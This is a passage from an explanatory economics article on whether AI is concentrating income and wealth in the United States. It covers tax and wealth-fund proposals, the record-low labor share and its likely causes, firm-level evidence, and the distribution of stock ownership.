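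This plan suits an economy of companies with few workers, since the public would own part of each large company no matter how few people it employed. But the tax authority would need to value each company, which is easy for firms on the stock market but hard for a private one like Medvi.

In *Three Observations* (2025), Altman warned that the balance of power between capital and labor "could easily get messed up". In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns to American citizens. AI companies would provide part of the starting money, according to Fortune (2026).

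In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned more bluntly of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Fortune, 2026). He noted that Elon Musk's fortune of nearly $700 billion already exceeded John D. Rockefeller's at the height of the Gilded Age, before most of AI's economic effects had arrived. Amodei called for progressive taxation, and he and Anthropic's other co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, considered the remedies more valuable than the warnings.

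*Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) summarises a later essay in which Amodei gave more detail. He suggested that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, governments could tax "relevant companies" or raise the capital gains tax to pay for a universal basic income. He also suggested tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance for people forced into lower-paid jobs. Unlike the other measures, the employer incentives would keep people in jobs where they have leverage because they could threaten to stop working. A basic income replaces lost wages but does not give recipients that leverage.

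The main objection is political. In *Ezra Klein Interviews Sam Altman on the Artificial Intelligence “Revolution”*, Klein asks whether the people gaining this wealth and power will really volunteer to be taxed more. If the bargaining argument is right, workers would also have less power to demand these taxes as the need for them grew. Amodei argues that the rich should support a good tax out of self-interest, because otherwise they will "get a bad version designed by a mob" (quoted in Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*, 2026). That threat is credible only while the public can still impose a tax, which is a good reason to pass one early.

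A willing government would still have to find something it could tax. Critics of a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for, point out that the companies decide how to count them and could reduce the number without changing the service. Income may also leave the country, as when a British founder pays an American AI company and part of what once went to British workers goes abroad as a fee. In Wossnig's simulation, taxes on corporate profits, robots or computing mostly miss that income. Britain could instead tax the AI company's sales to British customers, or the fee when it is paid abroad.

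## Is AI already concentrating income and wealth?

American workers' share of income is at its lowest level on record, but most of the decline came before generative AI, and there is little evidence that AI caused the decline since then. AI's effect on wealth is easier to see. It has made the owners of a few large companies much richer, and those companies employ thousands of people.

### The record low

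US workers received 52.8 percent of nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The bureau's first estimate, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), was 52.9 percent, already the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share was 63.9 percent in the first quarter of 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026), so it has fallen by about 11 percentage points in 26 years. US gross domestic product (GDP) is roughly $31 trillion, and nonfarm businesses produce about 76 percent of it, so 11 points of their output is worth about $2.6 trillion a year.

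The labor share fell again in the third quarter. The index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) dropped by 0.7 percent, which puts the share at roughly 52.5 percent, though the exact level depends on revisions to earlier quarters. The index was 1.6 percent lower than a year before, which means the share fell by nearly 0.9 percentage points. It has fallen by an average of about 0.4 points a year since 2000, so the decline has sped up.

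This statistic is hard to apply to one-person companies. If the business is unincorporated, the bureau has to estimate how much of the owner's income is pay, which it does by assuming that the owner earns the same per hour as employees in the same sector. If a solo founder made $10 million this way, the bureau would count a normal wage as labor income and nearly all the rest as capital income. If the founder instead received the $10 million as a salary from an incorporated company, all of it would count as labor income.

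### Why the Commerce Department's figure is lower

The Commerce Department publishes a different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income (all the income that production in the country generates, which in principle equals GDP). That share fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half. The department's annual series, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026), shows a decline from 53.0 percent in 2021 to 50.9 percent in 2025.

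The department counts only what employees receive, whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics adds its estimate for the self-employed. The department also divides by the income of the whole economy instead of business output alone. That includes governments and nonprofits, where wages make up most of the output, and the rent that statisticians treat homeowners as paying to themselves, almost none of which goes to workers. The gap between 52.8 and 49.6 percent is therefore mostly a difference in definitions, not a three-point loss for workers in one quarter.

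Total pay may still have risen in the third quarter, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent after inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Workers did worse in the second quarter, when real hourly pay fell at an annual rate of 3.1 percent. It was also slightly lower than a year earlier, although output per hour had grown by 2.2 percent over the year.

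### Is AI the cause?

Most of the decline happened too early for current AI to have caused it. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in a speech on 12 November 2026 that the labor share had stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (summarised in EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows the share mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. The share had therefore lost about 7 of the 11 points more than a decade before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

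The Commerce Department's series also fits badly with an AI explanation. Employees' share fell by 1.3 points between 2021 and 2022, then by only 0.8 points over the next three years. Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, found a similar pattern in nonfinancial companies' return on capital. Phillips quotes him describing a "level shift" between the years before and after the pandemic. A gradual spread of AI would more likely produce a gradual rise in returns.

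The recent acceleration in the labor share's decline is a better candidate for an AI effect, because it came as AI agents were improving quickly. But the first official estimates for the second quarter suggest that the drop was mainly due to rising prices. The labor share is the labor cost per unit of output divided by the price of that unit. Labor costs per unit rose at an annual rate of 1.3 percent, while prices rose at 7.0 percent. At those rates, the labor share would fall by about 0.7 percentage points in one quarter, close to the drop from 53.7 to 52.9 percent that the bureau first reported.

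Higher productivity can lower the labor share by reducing labor costs per unit, but it contributed little here. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.4 percent, below the average of 2.1 percent since 1947. With the same pay increases and no productivity growth, about three-quarters of the fall would still have happened. AI could also have contributed by making it harder for workers to win raises that kept up with prices, but these figures can't show whether it did.

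Import taxes also distort the bureau's measure. Suppose businesses produce $100 of output and pay workers $60. If new tariffs add $2 to prices and the government collects the $2, measured output rises to $102 and the labor share falls from 60 to 58.8 percent, although owners have gained nothing. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), Joel Prakken removes taxes on production and imports from the calculation. His version of the labor share fell from 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022, but has not declined since ChatGPT appeared.

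This result is striking because Prakken expects AI to lower the labor share. He considers AI agents near-perfect substitutes for workers in some occupations, and calls a falling labor share the "surefire marker" of their adoption. He also acknowledges that early effects in a few industries may not show up in the average, or that the effects may take longer to appear. His data end in the first quarter of 2026, so they exclude the two most recent declines.

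Barr's view of the longer trend is compatible with this. He said that changes in how statisticians assign income to labor and capital explain part of the fall, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. Prakken's series also fell by eight points before 2022. AI could add to each of the three factors Barr cited from existing research to explain the decline: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and weaker bargaining power.

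Barr was mostly warning about the future. IANS's *US* (2026) reports that he said in the speech there had been "relatively little displacement of workers by AI" and that it was making some workers more productive. But he also saw signs that AI was replacing labor in some sectors, particularly younger and less experienced workers. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he described two possible outcomes. AI could become cheap and widely available, helping small businesses, or a handful of companies could dominate it and send more income to their owners.

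Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, also expects the decline to continue but doesn't think AI started it. He told Fortune that the productivity gains behind today's high profits largely predate the AI boom. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, attributes those gains to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. Daco thinks workers' share could fall below 50 percent if the gains keep going to owners and a few firms. A few companies also captured the early gains from computing in the 1990s, but cheaper software then spread and wages rose. Roytburg cautions that AI might not follow the same timetable.

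Batten (2026) reports in *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged* that corporate profits grew by 9.1 percent in the second quarter and by 22.8 percent over four quarters. Some of this growth could come from the AI boom even if AI has replaced no workers. A company that buys servers spreads the cost over several years in its accounts, while the seller records its profit at once, so total profits can rise during a building boom before the servers have done much work. The size of this effect is unclear, and many of the machines come from abroad. Net imports of large computers reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023, according to Roytburg.

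### Evidence from firms and workers

Studies of individual firms could reveal effects that don't show up in a national average. Barr cited several in a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026), and found little evidence of job displacement across the economy. He relied on a survey of corporate executives by Salomé Baslandze and colleagues and a study of firms' job postings by Jessica Liu and Douglas Webber, both published in March 2026. The survey depends on what executives know and are willing to say. Job postings measure the positions a company wants to fill and may be a poor guide to what it pays existing staff.

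The evidence is more worrying for people starting out. Citing research by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory at Anthropic, Barr said that AI may have made it harder for young workers to enter some occupations. Anthropic has an interest in this subject, but it has little obvious reason to exaggerate how much its products harm job applicants. A company that stops hiring beginners can reduce its future payroll without laying anyone off, so counting only layoffs would understate the effect. Still, beginners earn less than experienced staff, and a slowdown in hiring them would take time to affect the national labor share.

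AI may also change how pay is divided among workers, which the labor share does not measure. Barr described an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses. AI cut the average time per task by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent, and those who had done worst without it improved the most. This could narrow pay gaps within an occupation, even if owners kept most of the additional income. But the workers who use AI are mostly well educated. In a Federal Reserve survey, 43 percent of workers with a graduate degree had used it in the previous month, compared with 10 percent of those with a high school education or less.

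Of the studies Barr cited, the most relevant to market concentration is an older one by Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), which used employees' résumés to estimate how much American firms invested in AI during the 2010s. Firms that invested more grew faster in both sales and employment, especially if they were already large. This pattern resembles that of the superstar firms of earlier decades. Generative AI may have different effects, but there is not yet comparable evidence of companies growing large with almost no staff.

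Barr also worried about concentration among AI developers. He cited Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who argue that access to more data and computing power gives the largest developers an advantage. AI can also help its owners build the next model, which could widen their lead. By November, however, Barr said competition had kept access to AI relatively broad and that some businesses might need only smaller, cheaper models.

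### What 1,000 one-person companies would add

If the United States had 1,000 one-person companies, each with $100 million of value added, together they would produce $100 billion, or about 0.3 percent of US GDP. Each company's value added would be about one and a half times Medvi's in 2025, if Medvi's payroll was small.

They would make up about 0.4 percent of nonfarm business output. If none of that money counted as wages, the labor share would fall by about 0.2 points, roughly a quarter of its decline over the past year. Producing the whole 11-point fall since 2000 would take about 50,000 such companies. No publicly known company of this kind has yet reached a $1 billion valuation, so such companies cannot explain the figures for 2026.

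The 0.2-point fall would be about the same whether the companies took sales from existing businesses or sold something entirely new. If they sold something entirely new, total output would grow and no worker would have to lose income.

The same 1,000 companies would matter more for wealth at the very top. At $1 billion each, they would be worth $1 trillion, and founders who had raised little outside money would own most of it. By Barr's figures, the richest 1 percent of households hold nearly $60 trillion, about a third of the national total. The 1,000 founders could hold over half a percent of the country's wealth.

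### Where the AI fortunes are

The largest AI fortunes have formed at companies with many employees. Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips, employs tens of thousands of people. Anthropic, which employs thousands, listed its shares in November 2026 at a market value of about $2 trillion, twice the combined value of the 1,000 imaginary companies.

Anthropic still has extremely few workers for its value. Even if it had 10,000 employees, it would be worth $200 million per employee, more than twice Instagram's sale price per worker. Unlike a one-person company, though, it has many employees who own shares. If employees together held 10 percent of the company, a figure chosen only for illustration, their shares would be worth $200 billion, or an average of $20 million for each of the 10,000. Barr said that a household needed $16.3 million to be among the richest 1 percent, while the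 median household had $215,000.

Employee ownership spreads the money among more people, but they are still a tiny and well-paid group. When a company pays an employee in shares, their value at that point can count as labor income. If the shares later rise in value, the increase is a capital gain. It appears in neither the Bureau of Labor Statistics' labor share nor gross domestic income, because both measure income from current production. AI can therefore concentrate wealth through rising share prices without changing the labor share.

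Most people can't expect their own investments to bring them much of those gains. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances, published in October 2026, the richest tenth of households held nearly three-quarters of all wealth and the bottom half held about 2 percent. Barr's July figure of 59 percent for the richest tenth came from a different data set, so the difference isn't evidence of a sudden jump. He also estimated that the 400 richest Americans held about 4 percent of national wealth, up from 3 percent in 2022. He called this estimate rough, and it doesn't separate AI from other sources of wealth.

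Ownership of shares is particularly unequal. According to the same survey, the 40 percent of households between the bottom half and the top tenth held 17 percent of publicly traded stock by value. Because the bottom half has so little wealth, the top tenth must own roughly four-fifths of the stock. If AI raises the value of the whole stock market, the average household in the top tenth gains about twenty times as much as the average household in the middle 40 percent.
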